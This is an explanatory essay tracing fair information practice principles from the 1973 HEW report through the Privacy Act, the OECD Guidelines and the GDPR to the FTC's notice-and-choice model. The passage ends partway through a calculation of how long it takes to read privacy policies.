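# From Willis Ware's Fair Information Practice Principles to data protection law and AI governance

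## The 1973 report and its code of fair information practice

Fair Information Practice Principles (FIPPs) are a family of principles for handling information about people. They set out what an organisation must make public about the records it keeps, what a person may see and correct, and how far the organisation may use the information for new purposes. Many national privacy and data protection laws are based on them, as Gellman notes in the history *Fair Information Practices* (2025).

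The Fair Information Practice Principles (FIPPs) derive from a code that an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) proposed in July 1973. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, chaired the committee when it reported. The committee wrote of "fair information practice", and the name FIPPs came later. It wanted Congress to enact a "Code of Fair Information Practice" backed by civil and criminal penalties.

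### The committee and its chairmen

HEW's agencies, including the Social Security Administration, held much personal information. Ware (2000) recalled in *info rights*, a mailing-list message, that the department's secretary, Elliot Richardson, had become worried about government misuse of this information. He also recalled that Congress had been discussing the Social Security number as a universal personal identifier. Richardson asked the committee, which first met in the spring of 1972, to identify the harms that automated personal data systems might cause, propose safeguards and means of redress, and examine how organisations used the Social Security number.

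HEW's 1973 report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, traced how the Social Security number had spread without anyone deciding that it should. The number began in 1936 as an account number for workers' earnings. In 1943 an executive order required federal agencies to use it for any new system of permanent account numbers for individuals, and in 1961 the Internal Revenue Service adopted it for taxpayers. By 1973 it was also the service number of all military personnel, banks had to obtain it from their customers, and most state motor vehicle departments collected it from drivers. It was a rather poor identifier, because more than 4.2 million people had two or more numbers, and thousands of others had at one time used a specimen number printed on a sample card that came with a new wallet. The committee opposed any universal identifier until safeguards against abuse were working,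 and it wanted people to have a legal right to withhold the number unless a federal statute required it.

The committee had 25 members, including state legislators, welfare officials, computer executives, a union official and private citizens. They included Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Arthur Miller, a Harvard law professor who had published *The Assault on Privacy* in 1971. The committee heard more than 100 witnesses from over 50 organisations and wrote to about 250 associations and interest groups. By its own account, most members probably felt no urgency at the start, and some expected technical access controls to prevent trouble, but the testimony changed their minds.

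There is good reason to attach Ware's name to the principles, but not to call him their sole author. He completed and signed the report, and presented its findings to a wider audience in a RAND paper of the same title, Ware (1973), *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. *Willis Ware*, an obituary page from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, credits him with having "conceived of" fair information practices. Ware sat on the advocacy group's advisory board. But the memo that first outlined the principles dates from 1972, before he took the chair. Frances Grommers, a physician who lectured at the Harvard School of Public Health, chaired the committee from May 1972 until January 1973, when she could not continue. The memo is in an archive of six of the committee's meetings, published by the legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle and described in the World Privacy Forum's *New Privacy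 Resource*. Gellman (2014) credits the committee with inventing the principles, and Ware claimed only to have "wound up chairing" it.

### Why existing law would not do

The committee complained that computerised record keeping could affect people much more easily than people could affect it. Computers let an organisation handle more data and share them across boundaries that had once kept files apart. They also shifted record keeping to technicians who seldom met the people described in the files.

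The National Driver Register was the committee's most exact illustration. It listed people whose licences a state had refused or withdrawn, so that another state would not unknowingly license them. Because searching had become easy, most states stopped picking out suspicious applications and checked all of them against the list. The automated search produced about 5,000 possible matches a day, which staff cut by hand to about 500 probable ones. Roughly a quarter of those were wrong, so some 125 people a day might have to prove that they had not lost their licences. At least one state put the whole burden of proof on the applicant. The harm was unintended, and the register's purpose was hard to fault.

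Courts were unlikely to correct this on their own. A person refused a job or a loan might never learn that a record was the cause. Anyone who did would struggle to win substantial damages, and few people could afford to sue a well-defended organisation for moral satisfaction. The committee also doubted that a general right to privacy, in statute or in the Constitution, would help much, since judges would have no precise definition to apply to records. It would have supported such a right for other reasons, but it thought legislatures had to write rules for records.

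### Privacy as mutuality

Existing definitions of privacy did not suit rules for records. In 1967 Alan Westin, a leading privacy scholar, had defined privacy as people's claim to determine for themselves when, how and to what extent others receive information about them. HEW's committee thought this gave too much control to the data subject, the person a record is about. Most records exist because two parties deal with each other. A borrower and a bank, for instance, both need a record of their loan, and neither can sensibly have sole control over it. The committee wrote that people who want such dealings must expect to "share rather than monopolize control".

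By the same reasoning, the committee rejected sole control by the data controller, the organisation that decides what personal data to keep and how to use them (the committee called it a "record-keeping organization"). Controllers commonly acted as if the decision were theirs alone. The committee proposed an alternative it called mutuality, in which the data subject should have a right to take part in deciding what a record contains, who may use it and for what purpose. Any use outside procedures that provided for this right would be an unfair information practice unless a law specifically authorised it.

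Five principles followed from this:

1. No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
2. People must be able to find out what a record holds about them and how the controller uses it.
3. People must be able to stop a controller from using information for a purpose other than the original one without their consent. Later law calls this purpose limitation.
4. People must be able to correct or amend a record about them.
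5. Any organisation that creates, keeps, uses or passes on personal records must make sure that the data are reliable for their intended use, and must take reasonable precautions against misuse.

Consent has a limited role in this scheme. It mainly protects the data subject against a change in the terms after the record exists. Even with consent, the controller must keep the data accurate and let the data subject see the file. The later American model of notice and choice instead relies mostly on disclosure and agreement.

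The committee acknowledged that mutuality also has a gap, because it supplies a procedure but no way to tell in advance which data anyone should record. A controller could follow fair procedures in running a system that should never have existed. The committee doubted that general criteria for creating systems were feasible, and Richardson had not asked for them. Instead, the committee gave designers questions to consider, such as whether they could achieve the same purpose without collecting the data.

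### The safeguards behind the principles

EPIC's summary of the report, like many others, gives only the five principles. In the proposed code, these were only headings for a long list of "safeguard requirements", which gave the code most of its practical force. The committee wrote one version for administrative systems, which organisations use to make decisions about individuals, and another for systems used only for statistics and research.

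Every controller with an administrative system would have to publish a notice about it once a year. The notice would give the system's purposes, the categories and number of people in it, the sources of the data, how long the data were kept, and every type of use and class of user. A controller planning to create or enlarge a system would have to give notice early enough for people to comment first. The committee wanted anyone with a view on the system to be able to comment, whether or not it would hold their data. This advance notice resembles a planning application more than a modern privacy policy, because it tells the public about a proposal while there is still time to object.

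The organisation would name one person responsible for the system, so that a dissatisfied data subject could find someone with authority. The controller would log every access to and use of the data, including who received them, and would tell data subjects on request what the log held about their own records. A person who found an error could then follow it up with everyone who had seen the faulty version. The FBI's computerised crime files lacked this safeguard. Once an arrest report had gone out, the FBI could not ensure that each recipient later learned how the case had ended. Controllers would also have to remove outdated data from computer-accessible files, though they could keep archives.

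The code would require controllers to set penalties for any employee who helped to punish a person for taking evidence of unfair practice to the authorities, the press or the public. The reasoning was that large systems were the work of many specialists, none of whom understood the whole, and managers often did not understand important parts. If staff were afraid to speak, abuses might never come to light.

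The committee relied on the courts for enforcement. It considered an independent federal agency that would register or license all automated personal data systems, which it called the "strongest" mechanism anyone had suggested. It rejected the idea because the systems were too many and too varied, licensing would be complicated and costly and might delay useful applications, and it doubted that the public would support an agency of the necessary size. It did not object to regulators in particular industries.

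Instead of relying on an agency, the code would let individuals sue, alone or as a class, for actual, liquidated and punitive damages, and recover their lawyers' fees if they won. Liquidated damages are fixed in advance, so the claimant does not have to prove the exact loss. Courts could also issue injunctions. These remedies fairly closely address the reasons the committee gave for why people did not sue. A person would still have to discover the violation, which the log and the annual notice were meant to help with.

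Congress had already imposed similar duties on one private industry. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender, insurer or employer that turned someone down because of a consumer report had to tell the person so and name the agency that supplied it. The committee considered the statute a strong precedent but found it inadequate. Consumers could have the contents of their file read to them, but they had no right to see or copy it, and had to trust the agency to read out everything. The committee recommended giving consumers the right to inspect and copy their files, and ending the exceptions that let agencies withhold medical information and the sources of investigative reports.

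### Statistical stereotyping and the limits of the code

A health information system run by one of HEW's own agencies tested how far such rights could reach. The system operated on an Indian reservation in the Southwest and held records on about 14,000 people. Staff used it to record every contact with a patient, schedule medical tests, and identify "high risk" groups for preventive care. The committee admired the system and thought patients would be worse off without it, but its members were uneasy about what the same design could do elsewhere. They imagined a patient with a past emotional disorder who comes in with a scratched wrist and blames a rusty nail. They asked whether the record would lead the clinic to commit this patient as a potential suicide, when it would have bandaged anyone else and sent them home.

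The high-risk label raised a more general problem, which the committee called "statistical stereotyping". An organisation studies a population, finds that people with certain characteristics tend to behave in a certain way, and then treats each person with those characteristics as if they will do so. In theory the remedy is to tell people about the label and let them contest it, but the committee warned that where an organisation has a large stake in predicting how its clients behave, "a lone individual could have considerable difficulty making his case".

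The warning points to a weakness in the code. Data subjects could challenge the accuracy, completeness and pertinence of data, and controllers had to keep data good enough for fair decisions. But a statistical rule can misjudge someone whose file contains no errors, because the inference from the group to the person is wrong. No safeguard required a controller to disclose or justify that inference.

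In a footnote, the committee observed that computers were already acting as "surrogates for human decision makers" in running large power systems, industrial processes and high-speed trains. It also left the social risks of these uses outside its report, because they typically need no identifiable information about people, or only a little for a short time. The code covers harm done to people through records about them, so it does not apply to a city blackout caused by a computer, however serious the damage.

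### What Congress enacted

The code went to Congress during the Watergate scandal. A bill by Senator Sam Ervin and three colleagues originally went further than the 1973 committee had, covering both government and private organisations and putting them under a strong regulator. In *Senate Report No. 93-1183* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations quoted all five principles with approval, and it then narrowed the bill to federal systems. The two chambers settled their remaining differences in informal talks, and the *Privacy Act of 1974* became law on 31 December. Ware later described the 1973 report as the Act's foundation.

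In *History of the Privacy Act of 1974*, part of a manual for agencies, Bushkin and Schaen (1975) correctly matched each of the five principles to a provision of the Act. Agencies must publish annual notices of their systems, and an official who wilfully keeps a system without one faces a fine of up to $5,000. People may see and copy their records and ask for corrections, and a court can decide a disputed correction afresh. In places Congress went beyond the code. The Act covers paper files as well as computers, and it requires agencies to keep only information that is relevant and necessary to a purpose set by statute or executive order. This requirement partly fills the gap that mutuality had left.

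In other respects the Act is weaker than the code. The committee had judged a new use of data by the purposes of the system "as reasonably understood by the individual". The Act has eleven exceptions to its consent rule, and one of them lets an agency disclose a record for a "routine use", meaning any use compatible with the purpose of collection. The agency itself publishes the list of such uses. The Act also replaced the code's log of every access with an account of disclosures, which omits access by the agency's own employees in the course of their duties. Agencies must invite public comment on new uses of information, but they give advance notice of a new system only to Congress and the Office of Management and Budget. The Act has no counterpart to the code's rule against retaliation. The heads of the Central Intelligence Agency and of criminal law enforcement agencies may exempt their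 systems from most of the Act by issuing a rule, whereas the committee had wanted a specific statute for every exemption.

Congress also narrowed the remedies. A person harmed by an inaccurate record or an improper disclosure can recover damages only if the agency acted in an "intentional or willful" manner. The minimum award is $1,000 plus costs and lawyers' fees, and the law does not provide for punitive damages or class actions. The 1973 committee had thought a regulator unnecessary because it expected lawsuits to discipline controllers, but Congress weakened those lawsuits without creating a permanent regulator to compensate.

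The Act's largest omission was the private sector. The 1973 code would have applied to all automated personal data systems, but the Act's rules on records bind only federal agencies and the contractors that run systems for them. At the Senate hearings, the American Civil Liberties Union had argued for full coverage, pointing out that the five largest retail credit companies held files on 54 million people and that a medical bureau serving life insurers held information on 13 million. Congress referred the question to the temporary Privacy Protection Study Commission, whose members included Ware, and in the meantime left most companies free to keep records about people without following the code.

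## From the 1973 code to the OECD Guidelines and the GDPR

European data protection law now centres on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which contains some version of all five 1973 principles. Europe probably did not take them from the United States, because Europeans were legislating before the HEW committee first met, and the committee read their work. American influence came later, through an international agreement about data flows, and was only partial.

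### Parallel beginnings

The West German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in autumn 1970. It covered only the state government's files and created a Data Protection Commissioner under the state parliament's authority. The commissioner had to guard the files against unauthorised access and watch whether computers were shifting power from one part of government to another. HEW's committee, which described the law in an appendix, thought it protected the state's data more than it protected residents. The commissioner stopped the release of criminal records to a private research centre, but found out that a university clinic had a computer only by reading a newspaper report about a fire.

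In Britain, a committee under Kenneth Younger studied threats to privacy from private organisations and reported in 1972. It proposed ten safeguards for computer systems. Under the first, an organisation would hold information for a specific purpose and need authorisation to use it for any other, so the principle of purpose limitation was published there a year before the American code. The committee also wanted organisations to collect the minimum information necessary, decide in advance how long to keep it, and take care when turning value judgements into coded data. It asked the industry to adopt these safeguards voluntarily. The British Computer Society did so in its professional code, although only about a third of the country's computer professionals were members.

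Sweden went furthest. Many Swedes had opposed the 1969 census because much of it was designed for automatic processing, and the government asked an official commission to study the problem. The resulting Data Act took effect on 1 July 1973, the month HEW's committee reported. It gave data subjects free access to their data, a right to have it corrected or to file a rebuttal, and a veto over new uses. These rights closely resemble the American code, but the enforcement was quite different. Nobody could set up an automated system of personal data without a licence from a new Data Inspectorate, a kind of regulator that HEW's committee had refused to recommend.

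The committee acknowledged reviewing reports from Britain, Sweden and Canada. This does not prove that it borrowed any particular rule, but the Americans had at least as much opportunity to borrow at this stage as the Europeans did.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, had been studying privacy and technology since 1968. Its ministers adopted ten principles for private data banks in September 1973 and a similar set for the public sector in 1974. An explanatory report on the first set cited the American Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 as a model, not the 1973 code. *Resolution (73) 22 on the Protection of the Privacy of Individuals* (1973), which contained the first set, went beyond the five American principles in some respects. It called for limits on how long organisations keep certain data and said they should generally not record details of a person's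 intimate private life. It was weaker on new uses of data, which needed only "appropriate authorisation" rather than the data subject's consent.

By the mid-1970s many advanced economies had arrived at much the same principles, with a speed that the OECD's *The Evolving Privacy Landscape* (2011) calls "remarkable". The paper credits the US HEW report with the first explicit reference to "fair information practices", though the principles themselves came from several countries at about the same time.

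### The American route into the OECD text

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries that promotes growth and trade, drew up the first international statement of the principles. The American contribution came mainly through the Privacy Protection Study Commission. Ware was its vice chairman, according to a list of members in *S. 3435*, a White House file on a bill about the commission.

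The Privacy Protection Study Commission's *Personal Privacy in an Information Society* (1977) found that compliance with the Privacy Act was "neither deplorable nor exemplary". It also found that the Act's protections applied only to records that an agency retrieved by a name, number or other identifier, so an agency that searched by people's characteristics could avoid them entirely. Officials had predicted that the Act would cost $200–300 million a year, but its first year of operation cost about $37 million. The commission nevertheless opposed extending the Act to private companies. It expected customers and the threat of liability to discipline companies, and feared that a general law would give government too large a role in monitoring the flow of information.

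The same report restated the five 1973 principles as eight, which it derived from the Privacy Act: openness, individual access, individual participation, collection limitation, use limitation, disclosure limitation, information management and accountability.

In 1978 the OECD appointed a group of experts, led by Michael Kirby, chairman of the Australian Law Reform Commission, to write guidelines. The European members preferred wording close to the Council of Europe's resolutions, but the US delegates successfully insisted on using the Privacy Protection Study Commission's 1977 report as the main conceptual framework. The resolutions justified their rules solely by the need to protect individuals, whereas the US commission wanted to balance personal privacy against "society's information needs". The OECD's *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (1980)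 likewise refer to reconciling "fundamental but competing values such as privacy and the free flow of ...".

Five of the commission's eight principles reappear by name among the OECD's eight: openness, individual participation, collection limitation, use limitation and accountability. This is good evidence of American influence on the drafting, but the experts made changes. They merged access into individual participation, and combined internal use and outside disclosure into a single rule. They also covered private companies, which the commission had advised Congress not to do in a general law. The group included Spiros Simitis, by then Hesse's data protection commissioner, and worked with the Younger Report and a French official report as well as the American one. According to the OECD's 2011 history, Kirby has suggested that the group could also draw on the work of the Council of Europe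 and the Nordic Council.

### The trade motive and the eight principles

The OECD took up privacy partly because privacy laws had begun to obstruct trade. Sweden's Act required official permission to send personal data abroad. Austria, Denmark, France and Luxembourg also restricted such transfers because they feared that controllers would escape regulation by moving files to "data havens" with weaker laws. In its preface to the Guidelines, the OECD warned that such restrictions could seriously disrupt banking and insurance.

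Each side suspected the other's motives. Bing (1984) reported in *The Council of Europe Convention and the OECD Guidelines on Data Protection* that some American critics thought European governments were using privacy to shield their markets from US computer companies. Louis Joinet, then head of the French data protection authority, told an OECD meeting in 1977 that information was economic power and that a country might lose some of its sovereignty when information moved abroad.

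Europeans also had an older fear about identity records, dating from the Second World War. In *The History, Achievement and Future of the 1980 OECD Guidelines on Privacy*, Kirby (2010) recalled a Paris conference at which an audience member asked the French president why more Jews and resistance fighters had survived the war in France than in the Netherlands. The man's answer was that French identity cards were easy to forge, while the technically superior Dutch ones were not. Kirby's legal training inclined him towards the American emphasis on data flows, but he never forgot the man's point.

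The Guidelines, adopted in September 1980, offered a bargain. Each country would protect personal data according to common principles, and in return countries would generally not restrict flows to others that substantially observed them. There are eight principles:

1. **Collection limitation.** There should be limits to the collection of personal data. Controllers should collect by lawful and fair means and, where appropriate, with the data subject's knowledge or consent.
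2. **Data quality.** Data should be relevant to their purposes and as accurate, complete and current as those purposes require.
3. **Purpose specification.** Controllers should state their purposes no later than the time of collection. Later uses should serve those purposes or others "not incompatible" with them.
4. **Use limitation.** Any other use or disclosure needs the data subject's consent or the authority of law.
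5. **Security safeguards.** Controllers should take reasonable precautions against loss, unauthorised access and similar risks.
6. **Openness.** People should have ready means of finding out what data exist, the main purposes of their use and who controls them.
7. **Individual participation.** People should be able to learn whether a controller has data about them, obtain the data in an intelligible form, and challenge both the data and any refusal.
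8. **Accountability.** The controller should answer for compliance with the other seven principles.

The table compares these with the five American principles and with Article 5 of the GDPR, which lists the regulation's principles. "New" marks a rule missing from the columns to its left.

| Subject | HEW's five principles (1973) | OECD Guidelines (1980) | GDPR Article 5 (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
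| Openness | Principle 1: no secret systems | Paragraph 12 | 5(1)(a): transparency |
| Access to one's record | Principle 2 | Paragraph 13 | Missing here, but a right under Article 15 |
| New uses | Principle 3: only with consent | Paragraphs 9–10: compatible purpose, consent or legal authority | 5(1)(b): compatible purpose |
| Correction | Principle 4 | Paragraph 13(d) | 5(1)(d): controller's duty, with a right under Article 16 |
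| Reliable data | Principle 5 | Paragraph 8 | 5(1)(d): accuracy |
| Protection against misuse | Principle 5 | Paragraph 11 | 5(1)(f): security |
| Limits on collection | Missing | New: paragraph 7 | 5(1)(c): only what the purpose requires |
| Lawfulness and fairness | Missing | New: paragraph 7, for collection | 5(1)(a): for all processing |
| Limit on storage time | Missing | Missing | New: 5(1)(e) |
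| Accountability | Missing | New: paragraph 14 | 5(2): controller must also be able to prove compliance |

The detailed safeguards behind the 1973 principles required a named person in charge and the removal of outdated data from computer files, so two of the gaps in the American code are smaller than they look. The OECD's limit on collection is a more substantial addition because mutuality included no such rule, though the OECD text does not specify the limit. Bing also pointed out that the Guidelines do not restrict the kinds of purpose a controller may state, so a controller with a very broad purpose can justify collecting a great deal.

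### One hospital record under three texts

The rules on new uses differ more than the table shows. Suppose a hospital that treated a woman for asthma now wants to use her record, with her identity attached, in a study of asthma drugs.

Under the 1973 code, a hospital would have to ask a patient before using her record in a drug study. HEW's committee allowed uses within the system's stated purposes, as the data subject would reasonably understand them, and required explicit, informed consent for anything else. The patient would probably expect the hospital to use her record for treatment and billing, but not for the study. If she refused, the hospital would have to leave her record out.

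Under the OECD Guidelines, the hospital would first ask whether the study was "not incompatible" with treatment. If it was compatible, the hospital could specify the new purpose and go ahead without her consent. The principles contain no test of compatibility, so the answer depends largely on national law and the hospital's judgement.

The GDPR does supply a test, which requires a controller to consider any link between the old and new purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive they are, the possible consequences for the data subject, and safeguards such as encryption. The GDPR presumes that scientific research is compatible with the original purpose if the controller takes precautions, such as replacing names with codes where the study allows. Because health data have extra protection, the hospital would also need a specific exception, for example under a national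 research law. It would have to tell the patient about the new purpose beforehand. She could object on grounds relating to her own situation, but her objection might fail if the study served a public-interest task.

Giving the same record to a life insurer would almost certainly fail the GDPR's test. The insurer's purpose has little to do with treatment, the patient spoke to her doctors in confidence, and she might have to pay more for insurance. The hospital would normally need her explicit consent, as it would have under the 1973 code.

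For some uses, therefore, the hospital, as controller, now decides whether a patient's data may be used, where she could once veto it, and a regulator can review the decision. This makes medical research easier, since a study that includes only people who agree may give distorted results. But the patient has to trust the hospital's assessment and the regulator's willingness to check it.

### From Convention 108 to the GDPR

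While Kirby's group worked on the Guidelines, the Council of Europe was drafting a binding treaty, Convention 108, which it opened for signature in January 1981. Some people helped draft both texts, and Bing found that the two mostly agreed and that one could hardly tell that a human rights organisation had written one and a trade organisation the other.

The GDPR follows the Convention rather than the OECD Guidelines on three points. Under the Convention, a controller's purposes had to be legitimate as well as specified, and controllers could not keep data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose required. The Convention also required special safeguards for sensitive data, such as those on health, political opinions or criminal convictions. The OECD's experts had left out a list of sensitive data, partly because some of them held that data become sensitive only through their context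 and use.

Trade also helped spread the Convention. Its members could not block data flows to one another solely to protect privacy, so joining secured a country's access to the international market for information services. Bing thought this was the main reason the United Kingdom signed. The United Kingdom, which had left the Younger safeguards voluntary, passed a Data Protection Act in 1984. The Convention came into force the next year.

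The EU adopted its Data Protection Directive in October 1995 because differences between national laws were still hindering the movement of data within its single market. According to its preamble, the Directive's principles give substance to and amplify those of Convention 108. The OECD concedes that the influence of its Guidelines on the Directive is "less clear". The documented European lineage therefore runs from the early national laws through the Council of Europe to the Directive, and does not include the American code.

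The claim of American descent is stronger outside Europe. Australia's Privacy Act of 1988 drew directly on the OECD Guidelines, and the Canadian code that became law in 2001 used them as a starting point. Both laws therefore have an American ancestor through the 1977 report.

### What Europe added

A directive sets goals that EU member states must achieve through their own laws. The GDPR, adopted in 2016 and applied since May 2018, is a regulation, so it directly binds controllers in every member state. It also applies to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

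A controller needs a lawful basis for everything it does with personal data. The GDPR, like the Directive before it, recognises six:

- the data subject has consented;
- the controller needs the data for a contract with the data subject;
- a legal obligation requires the processing;
- the processing protects someone's vital interests, usually their life;
- the controller is carrying out a public task;
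- the controller has a legitimate interest that the data subject's interests do not outweigh.

An employer that reports salaries to the tax office relies on a legal obligation, and a bank that looks for fraud may rely on legitimate interest. Neither needs consent. In this respect the GDPR differs from a model of notice and consent, though cookie banners may suggest otherwise. A controller with a lawful basis must also follow the other principles, so even a company with valid consent must limit what it collects, keep it secure and delete it in time. Legitimate interest is the weak point, because the controller weighs its own interests against other people's and may hear no objection unless a data subject or a regulator finds out.

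Every member state must have an independent regulator that can investigate controllers, order them to stop processing and fine them. For the most serious breaches the maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta, the owner of Facebook, €1.2 billion for sending European users' data to the United States without adequate protection.

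European experience partly supports the 1973 committee's doubts about licensing every system. Sweden licensed them anyway, Britain's 1984 Act made controllers register, and the 1995 Directive generally required them to notify the regulator. The GDPR abolished the general duty to notify, on the ground that it created burdens without always improving protection. The committee was right about universal registration, but it had treated registration and a general regulator as more or less one proposal, and Europe kept its regulators after dropping registration.

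Controllers must instead carry out an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk. They must describe the planned processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out how they will reduce the risks. If a high risk remains, they must consult the regulator before they start. The assessment is more thorough than the advance notice in the 1973 code but less public, because controllers must seek data subjects' views only "where appropriate" and need not publish the assessment.

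Article 22 of the GDPR also restricts some automated decisions. The European Commission proposed rewording that article in its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025.

### The OECD Guidelines today

The OECD has revised its *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980) once, in 2013. The revision left the eight principles essentially unchanged and concentrated on putting them into practice. Controllers should now run a risk-based privacy management programme and report significant security breaches, and governments should maintain enforcement authorities with enough money and expertise. These changes moved the Guidelines closer to the European model.

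The OECD Guidelines remain a political commitment without legal force. The OECD reviewed them in 2021, consulting a group of more than 60 experts, and concluded that the text needed no further revision. Every government that answered its questionnaire had privacy legislation and an enforcement authority. That is a low standard, since a country can meet it with a patchwork of laws for particular industries. The OECD scheduled its next report on the Guidelines' continued relevance for 2026.

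The United States accepted the Guidelines in 1980 without passing a general law for private companies. Its Department of Commerce instead wrote to 750 corporations and urged them to adopt the principles voluntarily.

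## The FTC's notice-and-choice model and its critics

When shopping moved onto the web in the mid-1990s, the United States still had no general privacy law for companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition agency, held its first workshop on online privacy in April 1995. It could act against "unfair" and "deceptive" business practices, but it generally could not require companies to follow the fair information practice principles or even publish a privacy policy. It therefore encouraged companies to describe their practices voluntarily, and treated a false description as deception. This model became known as notice and choice.

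### Eight principles become five

Landesberg, Levin and colleagues (1998), in *Privacy Online*, a report that FTC staff wrote for Congress, reviewed privacy codes from the United States, Canada and Europe. They found five "core principles" common to all of them:

1. **Notice.** A company should disclose its practices before it collects any personal information.
2. **Choice.** People should have options about uses beyond those needed to complete the transaction.
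3. **Access.** People should be able to see the data about them and contest errors.
4. **Integrity and security.** Companies should keep data accurate and protect them from loss and misuse.
5. **Enforcement.** Some mechanism should ensure compliance and give injured people a remedy.

The report called notice the most fundamental principle, because people cannot choose, inspect or complain if they do not know what a company does. But a company can give honest notice of almost any practice. The list omits the OECD's limit on collection and keeps purpose limitation only as choice, which could mean no more than an opt-out. If an online bookshop wanted to sell its customer list, the 1973 code would require it to ask each customer first, while the FTC's version would let it sell the name of everyone who had not ticked a box to refuse. The guidelines that trade associations sent to the FTC offered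 adults only opt-outs.

In *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles*, the legal scholar Fred Cate (2006) objected that every principle on the list except security was procedural. He is largely right, but he twice overstates what the FTC left out. He says data quality is completely missing, but in its 1998 report the FTC asked companies to keep data accurate and to destroy or anonymise outdated data. He also says the FTC dropped enforcement in 2000, but in that year's report the FTC still called enforcement essential.

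### The website surveys

In March 1998, forty FTC staff spent two weeks searching 1,402 commercial websites. In the main random sample of 674 sites, 92% collected personal information, 14% disclosed anything about what they did with it, and about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy. The FTC counted even an invitation to join a mailing list as a disclosure. One medical clinic asked visitors to its site about their insurance company and medical problems without saying who would receive the answers.

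Of the 212 children's sites in the survey, 89% collected personal information from children and fewer than 10% gave parents any control over it. Congress responded that year with the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. The FTC preferred to wait on rules for adults. In July it told a House subcommittee that it would need new legal authority unless industry showed effective self-regulation by the end of the year (FTC, 1998). In 1999 a majority of the commissioners gave industry more time, although a Georgetown University survey had found that only 10% of sites touched on all four of notice, choice, access and security.

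For the FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000), staff surveyed a random sample of 335 busy sites and, separately, 91 of the 100 busiest. The first and last rows below cover all the sites, while the other rows cover only sites that collected personally identifying information.

| Share of sites with | Random sample | Busiest sites |
|---|---|---|
| Any privacy disclosure | 88% | 100% |
| Notice | 55% | 89% |
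| Choice | 50% | 67% |
| Access | 43% | 83% |
| Security | 55% | 74% |
| All four, at least in part | 20% | 42% |
| A seal from a self-regulatory programme | 8% | 45% |

The rise in disclosure from 14% to 88% in two years overstates the change, because the 2000 sample came only from sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month, while the 1998 sample included many small businesses. Among the most popular sites, which make a fairer comparison, disclosure rose from 71% to 100%.

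The FTC voted three to two to ask Congress to require notice, choice, access and security on all consumer websites. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the FTC's report "embarrassingly flawed". Swindle complained that it had not weighed the costs of legislation, and that its survey measured what sites disclosed about access and security, not whether they provided them. If a site needed to offer only one of the two kinds of choice the FTC looked for, the share meeting all four principles rose to 27% in the random sample and 63% among the busiest sites.

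Swindle was right about what the survey measured, but the survey could understate a site's protections as well as overstate them. A secure site might not mention its security, while another could earn credit for access merely by letting people update an email address. One part of the survey did compare practice with disclosure. Staff checked whether other companies, mostly advertising networks, were trying to place cookies on visitors' computers. They found this at 57% of the sites in the random sample, and only 22% of those sites disclosed it. This finding is better evidence for the majority's case than the headline figure of 20%.

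Congress did not pass the law. It had already written a version of notice and choice into the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which makes banks and other financial institutions send customers a privacy notice every year. Customers may opt out of some transfers of their data to outside companies, but those who object to any other practice have to find another bank.

### Broken promises and the Sears case

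Without a general privacy statute to enforce, the FTC came to typically bring privacy cases against companies that had broken their own privacy policies. This gave companies a reason to promise little, since a vague policy is hard to break. The FTC sometimes went beyond such cases. McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), describe the FTC's action against Cartmanager, which supplied shopping-cart software to online shops and secretly rented out their customer lists. Cartmanager had no privacy policy of its own, so the FTC argued that it had acted unfairly by violating its clients' policies.

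The case against the retailer Sears raised a harder problem, because Sears had disclosed what it was doing. From April 2007 to January 2008, it invited some visitors to its websites to join an online "community" and offered $10 to those who kept research software on their computers for at least a month. The invitation said the software would track their "online browsing". According to the FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Sears Holdings Management Corporation* (2009), the software tracked nearly everything they did on the internet, including secure sessions with other companies. It sent Sears the text of bank statements, records of prescriptions and library loans, and the senders and subjects of some emails.

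Sears explained much of this in a licence agreement, which it displayed in a box ten lines at a time. The description of the tracking began at about the 75th line. Customers then had to tick a statement saying they had read and accepted the agreement. The FTC nevertheless alleged deception, arguing that the prominent description had led people to expect much narrower tracking. Sears settled, so no court ruled on this theory, and the FTC noted that a complaint is not a finding that anyone has broken the law.

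The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2009) summarises the settlement. Sears had to destroy the data. Before installing any tracking software in future, it had to describe the tracking on a separate screen and obtain express consent. The FTC had rejected Sears's buried notice, but the order did not stop Sears from recording people's banking sessions again if it told them clearly and they agreed.

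In 2018 the FTC relaxed the consent requirement it had imposed on Sears. The company had complained that its mobile apps needed express consent even to remember what a customer had put in a shopping basket. In its *Order Reopening and Modifying Order*, the FTC agreed that such requests were "burdensome and counterproductive" where people already expected the collection, and might wrongly suggest that something unusual was happening. It exempted software that records only its own settings, functioning and use. Consumers Union and two other groups wanted to limit the exemption to data necessary for a service the customer had requested, but the FTC refused.

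Under this approach, which the FTC had adopted as general policy in 2012, companies offer customers a choice only about practices that do not fit the customer's relationship with the company. It resembles the 1973 committee's test of what the individual would reasonably understand. It should produce fewer pointless requests, but the company is the first to judge what its customers expect.

### The time it takes to read

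The economic argument for privacy policies starts from the market for used cars. If buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one, they will not pay the full price for a good one, and honest sellers suffer. Privacy policies should solve the same problem online by letting people compare companies before handing over their data. Swindle told consumers to "vote with your mouse". This works only if people read the policies, and McDonald and Cranor calculated the cost of doing so.

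Their formula multiplies the number of people by the time needed for one policy and the number of different sites each person visits in a year. For one person, the figures are:

- 2,500 words ÷ 250 words a minute = 10 minutes per policy
- 10 minutes × 1,462 sites = 14,620 minutes, or about 244 hours a year

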